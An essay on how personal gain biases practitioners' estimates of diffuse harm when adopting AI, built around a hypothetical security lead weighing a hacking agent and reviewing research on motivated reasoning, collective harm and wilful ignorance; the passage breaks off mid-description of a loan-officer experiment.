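# Motivated Reasoning in Decisions to Adopt AI: Personal Benefit Against Harm Spread Over Many People

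## The decision and the psychology behind it

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or recalls evidence. Psychologists have studied it in people reading health warnings, judging rivals and arguing about politics. It is also relevant to decisions about artificial intelligence, because people who use, buy or build AI at work often gain from it directly, while much of the harm falls on strangers. People who benefit in this way have a motive to judge the harm to be small, and may do so without realizing it.

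In a hypothetical case, the security lead of a mid-sized firm pays outside specialists for penetration testing, which means authorized attacks on the firm's own network that look for weaknesses before criminals find them. A vendor now offers an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, which could do much of this work for less money. Buying it would not be unusual. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by the security-testing body CREST in which 81% of providers of threat-led testing (tests modelled on real attackers' methods) used AI beyond experimentation, though with limited autonomy.

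The same abilities help attackers. Criminals increasingly adopt technology designed to find weaknesses in networks, according to Sandle's *AI-powered hacking tools are becoming a new weapon for cybercriminals* (2026). In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* (2026), Justin Elze points to incident reports of attackers successfully using AI testing frameworks. The agent is therefore dual-use AI, meaning its abilities serve both useful and harmful ends.

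One firm's purchase adds a little revenue for the vendor, a little demand for stronger versions, and one more installation that somebody could steal or misuse. If purchases like this make attacks slightly more common, the harm falls on thousands of organisations and their customers, and none of them could trace a loss back to this buyer. This is diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people that each loses little, though the total may be large. The total may also be tiny, or smaller than the protection the agent gives. The lead has to estimate it, and a personal stake can influence that estimate.

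The lead is a practitioner, meaning anyone who decides in their work whether to use, buy, deploy or build an AI system. A biologist who lets a chatbot write analysis code is also a practitioner. An adoption norm is a shared rule, formal or informal, about when and how people may use or build an AI system. For example, security leads across an industry might agree to buy hacking agents only from vendors that verify their customers. The stake matters here too, because a lead who already wants an agent from a less careful vendor has a reason to find the norm too strict.

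### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the memories, beliefs and rules of inference they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, and use the ones most likely to produce it.

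Experimenters create accuracy goals by making a wrong judgement matter more to participants without making any answer more attractive. Kruglanski and Freund, for instance, told participants that they would have to justify their judgements or that others would see those judgements. These participants relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays. In related work by Tetlock, telling participants that they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias when they were told before seeing the evidence, but not when they were told after seeing it and before judging. By analogy, if a lead learns only after three meetings with the vendor that the board will want a defence of the purchase, it is probably too late for that knowledge to reduce the lead's bias.

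In Kunda's account, directional goals do not let people believe whatever they like. People try to build a case that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and if they cannot, they usually accept the unwelcome answer. But they don't realize that their goals have led them to consult only part of what they know, and that they might have justified the opposite answer on another occasion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result.

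Kunda suggests that this could happen even if the wish only determines which question the lead asks. The lead asks "Would this agent make us safer?" and then looks for cases that fit, as people ordinarily do with a hypothesis, such as last year's missed patch or the slow report from the consultants. These details may all be true, but a different question, such as "Who else gains from a market in these agents?", would have brought up different facts. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found some evidence of this habit in 1980. Asking people for reasons that supported their answers to general-knowledge questions left their confidence unchanged, presumably because they had already thought of some, while asking for reasons against their answers lowered it.

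Klein and Kunda's experiment shows that motivated reasoning can shift people's judgments, but within limits set by the evidence. Students watched a man get a perfect score on sample history questions, expecting to play a trivia game either with him as a partner or against him. The expected opponents rated his knowledge lower than the expected partners did, but still above average, because they could not ignore the perfect score. They also thought that the average student was better at the task and that luck mattered more. A similar pattern may appear in a purchase. A lead who wants the agent can accept that attackers use such tools and still justify buying it by coming to believe that attackers all have them already, or that most victims would have been broken into anyway.

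In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reserve "motivated reasoning" for cases where a directional goal dominates, though they hold that the same person can have an accuracy goal at the same time. They list material incentives among the possible triggers, but some psychologists think that money matters only insofar as it affects a person's sense of who they are. Biased memory was central to Kunda's account, but a meta-analysis found a small effect, and later work suggests that it often plays no prominent role. The evidence is clearest for bias in how people evaluate information already in front of them.

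The review also describes a check on self-deception that works poorly when harm is spread over many people. Carpenter argued in 2019 that people distort their beliefs only as far as everyday life allows; someone who overrates their own athletic talent soon loses a race. Kunda's warnings likewise concern people who are harmed by their own illusions, such as those who play down early signs of skin cancer. A lead who underrates the harm to strangers' networks still gets the savings on schedule, and because the damage happens elsewhere, nothing in the lead's own experience corrects the estimate.

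Careful thought does not reliably prevent motivated reasoning either. In 1990, Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate might often increase bias in people who also want a particular answer, because the extra effort helps them justify that answer, but nobody had properly tested this. The evidence since then is mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which incentives for accuracy reduced motivated reasoning somewhat, and a continuing dispute over whether people who reason well are less prone to it or just better at rationalising. A long business case for adopting AI is therefore weak evidence that whoever wrote it was impartial.

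### Cognitive dissonance, and how far it still helps

Kunda's account draws a good deal on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger held that two inconsistent thoughts produce discomfort and that people relieve it by changing one of them. In a classic 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid participants to describe a dull task as enjoyable. Those who received a small payment later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, against a baseline of −0.45. A large payment did not produce this shift, because it gave people enough reason for what they had said. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, explains that the result was surprising at the time because reinforcement theory predicted the most change for the highest reward.

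Later researchers narrowed cognitive dissonance theory to cases where people freely choose an act with foreseeable bad consequences. On this view, people are troubled by the thought that they have been bad or foolish. Kunda treats the wish to avoid that thought as one more directional goal. The theory would fit the lead best after the contract is signed, when news comes of a break-in carried out with a similar agent.

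This part of the evidence has since weakened. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the standard test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The experimenters told some participants to write an essay against their own opinion, asked others to do so while stressing that they were free to decline, and had a third group write a neutral essay. Stressing this freedom made no significant difference to participants' attitudes afterwards, although the theory predicts that it should. Writing against one's own opinion did shift attitudes compared with writing the neutral essay. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries, members of the team discuss whether the experiment really made people feel free, and describe the older research as full of studies too small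 to be reliable.

So it would be unwise to predict that a lead who chose the agent freely will rationalise more than one who bought it on orders. Kunda called dissonance research the most extensive evidence for directional bias, and her 1990 case has therefore lost some of its support. The trivia experiment and the later work on how people evaluate evidence do not depend on dissonance research. The effect that survived is that arguing for a position may persuade the person arguing, so whoever drafts the business case for the agent could end up more convinced by it than the facts warrant.

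### Lying, error and prior belief

A liar knows that the claim is false or unsupported. If the lead privately thinks the agent is dangerous but tells the board otherwise, the lead is deceiving the board, and the remedy is to find out what the lead knew. A motivated reasoner sincerely believes the claim, so asking "Do you honestly think this is fine?" achieves little.

A lead who makes an ordinary error, because they are short of time or misread a threat report, may overestimate the harm as easily as underestimate it. Motivated errors tend to serve the person's interest, so they would change direction if that interest did.

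Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from the effect of prior belief, because people often already believe what they want to be true. A lead who has spent ten years watching automated tools help defenders will expect this one to help too, and will doubt reports to the contrary, even without wanting it to help. Kunda tried to separate the two in 1987 by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear, showed no such gap, and among women it appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured participants' beliefs about a policy separately from their support for it, then asked them to judge the quality of a study. Hutmacher and colleagues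 summarise the result as showing that beliefs and wishes both contributed. It will rarely be possible to say how much each contributed to a single decision.

### Three explanations for one purchase

Suppose the lead buys the agent while granting that such products help attackers elsewhere. The lead may have correctly judged that the benefits outweigh the harms, because the agent closes holes that criminals would have used and this firm's purchase adds almost nothing to what attackers can do. If so, better evidence of harm would change the decision.

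Competition may also force the choice. The lead may estimate the harm accurately and think the world would be safer if nobody bought these agents, but still buy one because rival firms, or the attackers themselves, will not wait. A rule that bound the others too would change this decision.

The lead's personal stake may instead have biased their judgement, so that they estimate the harm as lower than they would if they had nothing to gain. The same facts about another firm's purchase might worry them.

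These explanations can all be true at once, and probably often are. Pressure from rivals makes the lead want to buy, wanting to buy lowers their estimate of the harm, and the lower estimate makes the purchase look worthwhile on its merits. If the lead's judgement was biased, their confidence is weak evidence for the purchase, and somebody should weigh the benefits and harms again. The purchase may still be right, since biased reasoning can reach a sound conclusion.

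### Scientists who weighed it differently

Some practitioners weigh private gain against wider harm and decline to use AI. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 868 scientists who program, collected in July and August 2025. They asked only those who had not tried generative AI tools for research programming, or did not regularly use them, an open question about why. Of the 210 who wrote an answer, 45 (21.4%) raised ethical concerns, and the same number said that relying on the tools would stop them developing their own skills. The next most common reasons were having no need for the tools (42), finding that they saved no time (41) and doubting their accuracy (40). An answer could count under several headings.

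Many of the ethical answers concerned the environment or the conduct of AI companies. One respondent wrote that the environmental and social impact "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me". This respondent judged the harm to be large and the benefit small, and could be wrong about either. Someone who enjoys writing code, or writes little of it, loses almost nothing by refusing to use AI, and may find the harm easier to believe in for that reason.

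The survey provides less information about adopters. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask them how they had weighed the harms, so the data cannot show whether adopters judged the harms small, accepted them or never thought about them. Some adopters may overrate the benefit. The best single predictor of feeling more productive was how many lines of generated code a person accepted at once, and the researchers suspect that scientists may be judging their productivity by the amount of code produced rather than by whether they have checked it. The researchers also acknowledge that the less experienced users may be right about their gains. The respondents were a convenience sample, mostly from American universities, so the percentages describe this group and not scientists in general.

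### The order of the checks

The security lead's sense of having been fair is weak evidence that the decision was fair, so a check has to examine the steps the lead took to reach it. A lead who is inclined to refuse the agent should go through the same steps, since refusing can also bring comfort, status or a protected job.

1. Estimate the diffuse harm, roughly but in numbers, before deciding whether it matters.
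2. List what the lead could easily have found out about the harm and did not.
3. Compare the standard of proof the lead applied to evidence for the purchase with the standard applied to evidence against it.
4. Sort the justifications on offer, and set aside those that would excuse almost anything.
5. Test the claim that someone else would do the same thing anyway.
6. Ask whether earlier good conduct, such as years of careful security work, has been serving as permission.
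7. Only then try to tell a bent judgement from competitive pressure, because the two call for different remedies.

The estimate comes first because the later checks depend on it. Leads who have never put a figure on the harm cannot say how far their wishes have shifted their view of it. The same questions apply when a whole organisation makes the decision, but the people with a stake may not be the people with the knowledge. Adoption norms come last because the people who write them usually have a stake of their own.

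## Estimating a harm spread over many people

A diffuse harm totals N × c, where N is the number of people exposed and c is the average expected loss per person from the decision. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 50 euros is an expected loss of 0.05 euros.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hacking agent would save the security lead's firm 200,000 euros a year and test the network as well as the outside specialists do. The purchase would also add an expected loss of 0.05 euros a year for each of 10 million people, all customers of organisations that attackers might reach. The total harm is 10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000 euros a year, or two and a half times the saving. A lead who thinks only about the five cents per person will probably dismiss the harm.

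Five cents is an average, and perhaps nobody loses exactly that. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that criminals steal the firm's copy of the agent and use it in attacks that cost 200 million euros. That is 20 euros for each of the 10 million people, or an expected loss of 0.04 euros each a year. The firm's fee also helps the vendor build stronger versions, some of which will reach attackers, and this adds the remaining 0.01 euros. In most years nothing happens, but in a bad year some people lose their savings while most lose nothing.

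The value of c should be the harm that this purchase adds, which can differ a lot from an equal share of all the damage that hacking agents do. If 2,000 firms owned such agents and the agents caused a billion euros of damage, an equal share would be 500,000 euros, but a firm that guards its copy well adds less than that and a careless one adds more. The agent may also find holes that the specialists would have missed, and the lead should subtract the losses this prevents for the firm's own customers. For now the calculation assumes that none of the harm would happen if the lead declined. The replacement rate, the share that would happen anyway, needs a separate test.

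### Large groups weighed like small ones

People often fail to multiply the harm to each person by the number of people harmed, even when they have nothing to gain from skipping this step. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *One, Two, Many*, using a game with three roles. A decider chose how many units of a good to provide. Each unit could benefit a receiver, who was poorer than the other players, but every member of a group of 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers lost money on it. Each payer's loss per unit stayed the same, so the total cost grew with the group, and a decider who cared about the total should have provided fewer units when the group was larger.

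Deciders provided less with four payers than with one, but the average amount hardly changed beyond four. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2016), in *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*, a summary for general readers, describe a game with 32 payers in which the decider and the receiver each gained 1 per unit and each payer lost 1. Deciders provided 5.6 units on average, so the decider and receiver together gained 11.2 and the payers together lost 179.2.

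Since the decider profited in that game, selfishness could explain part of the result. To separate the motives, the experimenters also ran games in which only the decider gained and games in which only the receiver did. In each kind, around 40% of participants were not completely selfish but ignored the size of the group. These were not all the same people in both kinds of game, and the researchers estimate that about 65% were insensitive to group size in one way or another. Most of these participants cared about the payers but gave a large group about as much weight as a small one.

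An earlier version of the study, *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014), shows more clearly what a personal stake adds. In it, 383 students in Munich played with groups of 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers and could provide up to ten units. When deciders gained nothing, they provided an average of 3.32 units with six payers and 3.40 with forty. When they gained one token per unit, the averages were 5.83 and 5.68. The stake raised provision by about two thirds with forty payers, but provision was insensitive to group size with or without it.

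So a lead who dismisses a five-cent harm may be making an ordinary error. A personal stake can let the error go unnoticed, because someone who wants the agent has no reason to look for a mistake that favours buying it. Neglect of scale is therefore a reason to redo the sum, but it does not prove motivated reasoning.

Some of the flat pattern may reflect concern for the worst-off person rather than error. The receiver started with 5 tokens and everyone else with 15, so a decider who cared most about the worst-off person had a reason to provide five units however many people paid. Schumacher and colleagues found that these deciders and the selfish ones together did not account for the whole result. A firm saving money on consultants could rarely justify its choice this way, because it is seldom the poorest party.

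One possible explanation comes from Adam Smith, who thought that people judge by putting themselves in someone else's place. That is hard to do with a crowd, so they imagine a typical member. Here that is a customer who is five cents poorer, and imagining 10 million such customers feels much the same as imagining one.

Writing the total down may not be enough. In the 2014 version, deciders saw the whole group's payoff on screen and still provided about as much with forty payers as with six. But each participant saw only one group size, and Schumacher and colleagues conjecture that this kept size from standing out. They contrast their result with a 2007 experiment by Andreoni, in which people chose for groups of several sizes and gave more to larger groups, though not proportionally more. The lead could borrow that design by deciding first as if 10,000 people each bore the five cents, a total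 of 500 euros, and then as if 10 million people did. If the reasoning is the same both times, the lead has not taken the number of people into account.

### Whether a tiny contribution counts

A lead might accept the arithmetic and still say that one purchase makes no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The five mistakes are crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group does, looking only at single acts when a set of acts does the harm, and ignoring small chances, small effects on very many people, and effects too small to perceive.

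In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. After a thousand presses, the victims are in agony. Parfit held that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer does a little harm to each victim and a great deal in total, which is the N × c sum applied to pain.

Ignoring small chances is probably the most tempting of the five fallacies for a buyer of AI. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), a blog post, calls this the rounding to zero fallacy. In the running example, a lead who treats a 1 in 500 chance of theft as zero leaves 400,000 of the 500,000 euros out of the estimate.

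Parfit later dropped one of the five. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what people do together. On this later view, what counts is the effect of the single act, which c is meant to measure. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore acts with imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but found Parfit's three main arguments about such effects highly questionable.

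#### Kagan on thresholds

Parfit's argument assumes that imperceptible harm is real harm, which many people doubt. Kagan (2011) tried to do without that premise in *Do I Make a Difference?*, a defense of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. This view seems unable to condemn an act that changes nothing.

Kagan answers that many such acts have a small chance of a large effect. A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 places a new order only when 25 have sold, so most purchases have no effect and an occasional one causes 25 more birds to suffer. A buyer who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 birds, which is an expected effect of one bird. The crate size doesn't change this, since with crates of 100 the buyer would have a 1 in 100 chance of affecting 100 birds.

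Strictly, the effect of a single purchase depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one of them had not bought. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew in advance that the total would be 67 could buy without doing expected harm, but says that customers almost never know this.

Harms without an obvious threshold, like the torturers' buttons, need a different argument. Kagan imagines a machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to feel. With no switches on, the victim reports no pain. If no switch made a perceptible difference, the victim would give the same answer at every step and still report no pain with all thousand on. But the victim is in agony by then, so at least one switch must have made a perceptible difference. Kagan concludes that cases in which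 no single step matters are impossible.

#### Replies from Budolfson and Nefsky

The weak point in the chicken argument is the 1 in 25 chance. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that this month's sales won't be exactly 18,001, the only total at which one purchase would trigger the larger print run. The expected effect of buying one shirt is therefore close to zero, although Kagan's reasoning would put it at about one extra shirt.

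Budolfson argues that real supply chains are usually more like Richard's business than like a butcher whose count is unknown. Shops sell unsold meat for dog food, and ranchers respond to bad prices by feeding their cattle less. Even small buffers are enough if they are reliable. If Budolfson is right, the expected effect of one purchase is usually closer to zero than to the average effect per purchase.

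In *Featured Philosop-her*, Julia Nefsky (2016) goes further, summarising an earlier paper as arguing that some acts have no chance of making a difference. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr, 2024) partly defends Kagan's proof, arguing that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case. But people may be unable to perceive when an act crosses it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold may do no harm that counts.

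A separate worry is that the expected-harm calculation, even when it works, gives verdicts few people would accept. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms. Lavish, who drives an SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who hardly drives but occasionally takes an old car to the woods to hike. If the two trips release the same emissions, they have the same expected harm. Either that harm is too small to make Lavish's drive wrong, or it is large enough to make Green's wrong too. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

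*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man about a drop. Nefsky thinks that adding a pint can make real progress towards relieving the thirst without itself making the difference, so it need not be pointless. Reasons that ignore this progress, such as wanting to express concern, don't settle whether to add a pint, because someone who only wanted to express concern could hold up a banner instead.

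### Where each argument holds for AI

The N × c sum works best for theft of the agent. Criminals need only one stolen copy, and the chance that they take this firm's copy depends mainly on how the firm and the vendor protect it. Kagan mentions such cases in a footnote: each person has a separate chance of triggering the harm, whatever others do. The firm's effect does not depend on the combined choices of many buyers, so Budolfson's buffers do not reduce it. The puzzle about imperceptible pain does not arise either, because the harm is lost money, and losing five cents is a loss whether or not the person notices.

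The vendor's fee is more like the chicken. Suppose the vendor builds a stronger version for every 1,000 contracts, and each new version leads to 100 million euros of damage. If the lead has no idea where the count stands, the expected harm of one contract is 100 million divided by 1,000, or 100,000 euros. Spread over 10 million people, that is 0.01 euros per person, the figure in the running example.

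Budolfson's objection applies fully here if the vendor is large. When investors have already paid for the next two versions, one contract changes nothing, and the lead can reasonably put this part of the harm near zero. For a start-up that has fifteen customers and is deciding whether to continue, one contract could have far more than the average effect. A lead can rely on the objection only if they know something about how the vendor makes decisions. A lead who merely assumes there is a buffer is again rounding the harm to zero. In the example, dropping the 0.01 would still leave 400,000 euros of harm, twice the saving.

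Electricity use raises the same difficulty for people who refuse. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, some scientists gave environmental reasons for avoiding generative AI. Budolfson argues that one person switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power the plants produce. If that is right, one scientist's refusal to use a chatbot also has almost no effect, at least through electricity demand. If Kagan's reasoning is right instead, Nefsky's comparison applies. Two identical queries do the same expected harm, so if that harm makes a query wrong for someone who runs agents all day for little benefit, it makes the same query wrong for someone who rarely uses AI. The total harm still depends on the number of queries, and most of any reduction has to come from heavy users.

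Some harms from AI may have no clear unit of loss. One machine-written review on a shopping site makes the site's reviews very slightly less useful, and nobody could tell which review was responsible. The disagreement between Kagan and Nefsky matters most in such cases, and philosophers have not settled it. A cautious lead could estimate the damage done by a large number of these reviews and work out the average per review, while treating the result as rougher than an estimate of stolen money.

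Nefsky's account of the water cart seems most useful for an adoption norm. A lead who refuses to buy from careless vendors may help change how vendors behave, even if that one refusal does not decide the outcome. But this requires that enough other buyers might do the same, and the lead should be able to say why that is a real possibility. *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* (2023) covers a different reason an act might make no difference, which is that somebody else would otherwise do something similar. The replacement rate deals with this question.

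### Using a range for c

Even a lead who accepts the method has to guess at c. The chance of theft could be 1 in 500 or 1 in 20,000, and the lead could find a respectable argument for either. Kunda's limit on wishful conclusions is that people need a persuasive case for them, but the lead can make one more easily when nobody knows much about c. A lead who wants the agent can choose 0.01 instead of 0.05, which brings the total down to 100,000 euros and makes the purchase look worthwhile, without denying the harm or doing the sum wrongly.

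With the saving fixed at 200,000 euros and 10 million people exposed, the illustrative numbers work out like this:

| Expected loss per person (c), euros | Total harm, euros | Saving minus harm, euros |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.02 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 500,000 | −300,000 |
| 0.50 | 5,000,000 | −4,800,000 |

The break-even value of c is 0.02 euros. A lead who calculates this before estimating c knows which answer would justify the purchase, and the estimate will tend to favour it. It is safer to write down a range for c before comparing it with the saving, and better still to have someone who gains nothing from the purchase write it. The range should run from the lowest value a careful critic of the purchase would accept to the highest a careful supporter would accept, with a reason for each end. If the whole range lies below 0.02, the saving is larger than the harm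 on any reasonable estimate, and if it all lies above, the harm is larger. If the range includes 0.02, the calculation does not settle the matter, and the lead should say so instead of quietly picking a number from inside it.

The middle of a wide range can also mislead. Suppose the lead thinks that c is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.05 or 0.50. Its expected value is the average, 0.185, which gives a total harm of 1.85 million euros. The middle figure would give 500,000 euros. High values contribute most of the expected harm, so leaving out an unlikely but terrible outcome can make a harm look much smaller than it is.

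A lead who wants to refuse can misuse the same arithmetic. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance that everybody loses 500 euros raises c by 0.50 euros and the total by 5 million euros, and such a chance is easy to imagine and hard to disprove. Whoever adds it should have to explain how the loss would happen and why the chance is not 1 in a million. N needs the same scrutiny, because a lead can halve the estimate by counting only customers in one country, or double it by counting people the attackers could never reach.

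Sometimes no honest range will be narrow enough to help. Nefsky notes that it may be impossible to estimate the expected harm of a single car journey and weigh it against the benefit, and cites work arguing that deep uncertainty makes expected utility a poor guide for climate policy. Harm from AI agents may often be like this, particularly the part that depends on what vendors build next. The chance of theft is easier to study. With everything else in the example unchanged, the purchase breaks even when that chance is 1 in 2,000 a year instead of 1 in 500. The vendor may be able to tell the lead how it protects customers' copies and how often criminals have taken one. A lead who could easily ask but prefers not to is moving towards wilful ignorance.

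## Finding what the decision-maker chose not to learn

Wilful ignorance means avoiding easily available information about how one's choice affects others. The security lead could do this without misjudging any evidence. If they never ask how often criminals have stolen the agent, they have no figure to play down and can truthfully say they know of no problem.

To check for it, the lead lists the information about the harm that would have been easy to get, say by sending an email or reading for an hour, and crosses out whatever they tried to find. They then make the same list for the benefits. If plenty remains on both lists, the lead was probably busy or careless. If they looked into everything about the savings and nothing about theft, their wish to adopt the agent may have influenced which questions they asked. The next check covers how fairly they weighed the answers they got.

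The list needs a limit, because there is always more to read. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, argues that people have "obligations of inquiry" when they have a reasonable opportunity to learn a fact and knowing it would let a well-meaning person act better. By that standard, the list can omit facts that could not change any reasonable decision and facts that would take months to research. Spiekermann adds that people often avoid inconvenient facts unconsciously, so the finished list may surprise the lead.

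### The free button

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang had one participant, the "dictator", choose between two ways of paying the dictator and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the partner $1. Option B paid each of them $5. 74% of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more.

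Other dictators faced the same options without seeing the partner's payments. They knew that a random draw had already settled which of two games they were in, with equal chances:

| Option | Dictator receives | Partner receives if interests conflict | Partner receives if interests match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

They could click a button to find out which game it was, at no cost, but 44% did not. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the partner's, 75% chose B. Among all the dictators in the conflicting game, including those who had not clicked, only 37% chose B, half the rate in the version without hidden payments.

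A dictator who cared only about the final split, and would give up a dollar to make it fair, should have clicked to see the other player's payoff. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly when the consequences are plain but, when they can, use uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish. They called the freedom to do this "moral wiggle room".

Dictators might also leave the button unclicked simply because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because people feel less responsible for failing to do something than for doing it. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the partner's payments. Every dictator had to open one, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen which. Even so, 53% opened the folder that left them ignorant, and fair choices in the conflicting game fell from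 78% to 22%. The experiment had only 54 participants, half of them dictators, so each percentage is based on a small number of people.

Spiekermann also reports a more charitable reading, from earlier work with Weiss. Some participants may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain that their choice will leave somebody worse off. They may be following a lenient rule, and need not be hiding anything from themselves. A lead could hold the same view about strangers' networks. But the lead could end the uncertainty with one email, and if people ever have a duty to find out, the lead has one here.

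### Excuse or inattention

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of experiments with this design, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 treatment effects. About 40% of participants avoided the information. About 55% chose altruistically when everyone was told the consequences, compared with about 39% when participants could avoid learning them, a drop of 15.6 percentage points.

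The 40% is an average of very different results. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) looked at 14 of the published articles and found rates of ignorance from 16% to 73%. Ignorance is more common under time pressure. In one experiment, it fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. Some researchers, including a team working with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

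The samples in the meta-analysis came from Western countries, but a later experiment suggests that the effect also occurs elsewhere. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) reports a preregistered study of 7,978 people in 20 countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt and Japan. When participants knew the consequences, 60% chose the option that was better for the other person, compared with 41% when they could avoid knowing (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Telling participants that their choices would appear online made almost no difference, though the audience was made up of strangers who could not act on what they saw.

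These averages don't explain why people don't look. They may want an excuse, or they may be distracted or confused. Vu and colleagues tried to separate these reasons by comparing people who chose to learn the consequences with people who were told them automatically. Those who chose to learn were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically, as two members of the team explain in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. If distraction were the only reason for not looking, the two groups would have been about equally generous. Instead, generous people were more likely to choose to learn. The team concluded that ignorance is at least partly a way for people to shield themselves from their own judgement.

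The comparison can't support that conclusion. Take 100 people, 55 of whom would share if they knew the consequences. Suppose 16 of these 55 don't look because they are distracted. Of the other 45, suppose 24 don't look, some because they are distracted and some because they would take the extra dollar whatever they learned. Then 40 people stay ignorant and 39 share, as in the meta-analysis. Of the 60 who looked, 65% share, compared with the 55% expected if everyone knew, even though nobody wanted an excuse. Distraction alone can't explain the 7-point gap, but a mixture of distraction and plain selfishness would also produce it.

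Experiments that remove the selfish motive can better estimate how much ignorance that motive explains. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) added a control condition in which participants could learn the consequences without having to choose between looking good and earning more. Many still avoided the information. Exley and Kessler estimated that image concerns explain less than half as much avoidance as the usual method implies.

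Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same people make decisions in several settings. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose not to see what the charity would get. When they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4% chose not to see one charity's share, which was not a statistically significant difference. The share who avoided the information fell to 13.5% when one option was better and there was no trade-off. These results suggest that people may avoid information partly because it makes an easy decision hard.

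This matters for the security lead, since most of the 200,000 euros saved would go to the firm. The lead may be reluctant to learn about thefts because knowing would mean choosing between saving the firm money and protecting strangers from losses, which is unpleasant even for someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the choice.

Tho Pesch and colleagues did find excuse-seeking. Around 41% of the decisions to stay ignorant when the participant's own money was at stake came from people who looked at the information in both of the other settings. About half of these people (52%) gave generously when they could see everything and chose selfishly when they could avoid the information, as someone looking for an excuse would. Multiplying the two shares suggests that excuse-seeking explains roughly a fifth of the ignorance in that setting. The rest has other or unclear causes, and a third of it came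 from people who ignored the information in all three settings and were probably not paying attention.

An unasked question alone is therefore weak evidence that the lead was protecting a conclusion. It is still worth asking, because the missing fact has the same effect on the decision whatever the lead's motive was. Comparing what the lead asked about harms with what they asked about benefits adds some evidence about the motive, since an inattentive lead should miss facts of both kinds.

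### Loan officers who skipped the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), the economist Alex Chan made this comparison in an experiment on decisions made with an AI system's help. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender that was deciding on real $10,000 loans. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that Chan recruited 2,512 people online. Each reviewed pairs of unemployed applicants, in which the AI gave one applicant less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation about whom to fund, or override it and approve both loans.

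Participants were randomly assigned different bonuses. According to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, some received a fixed $0.50, and others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Before deciding, participants could ask for the AI's prediction of risk and for an explanation of that prediction, which might reveal that the AI had counted an applicant's race or gender against them.

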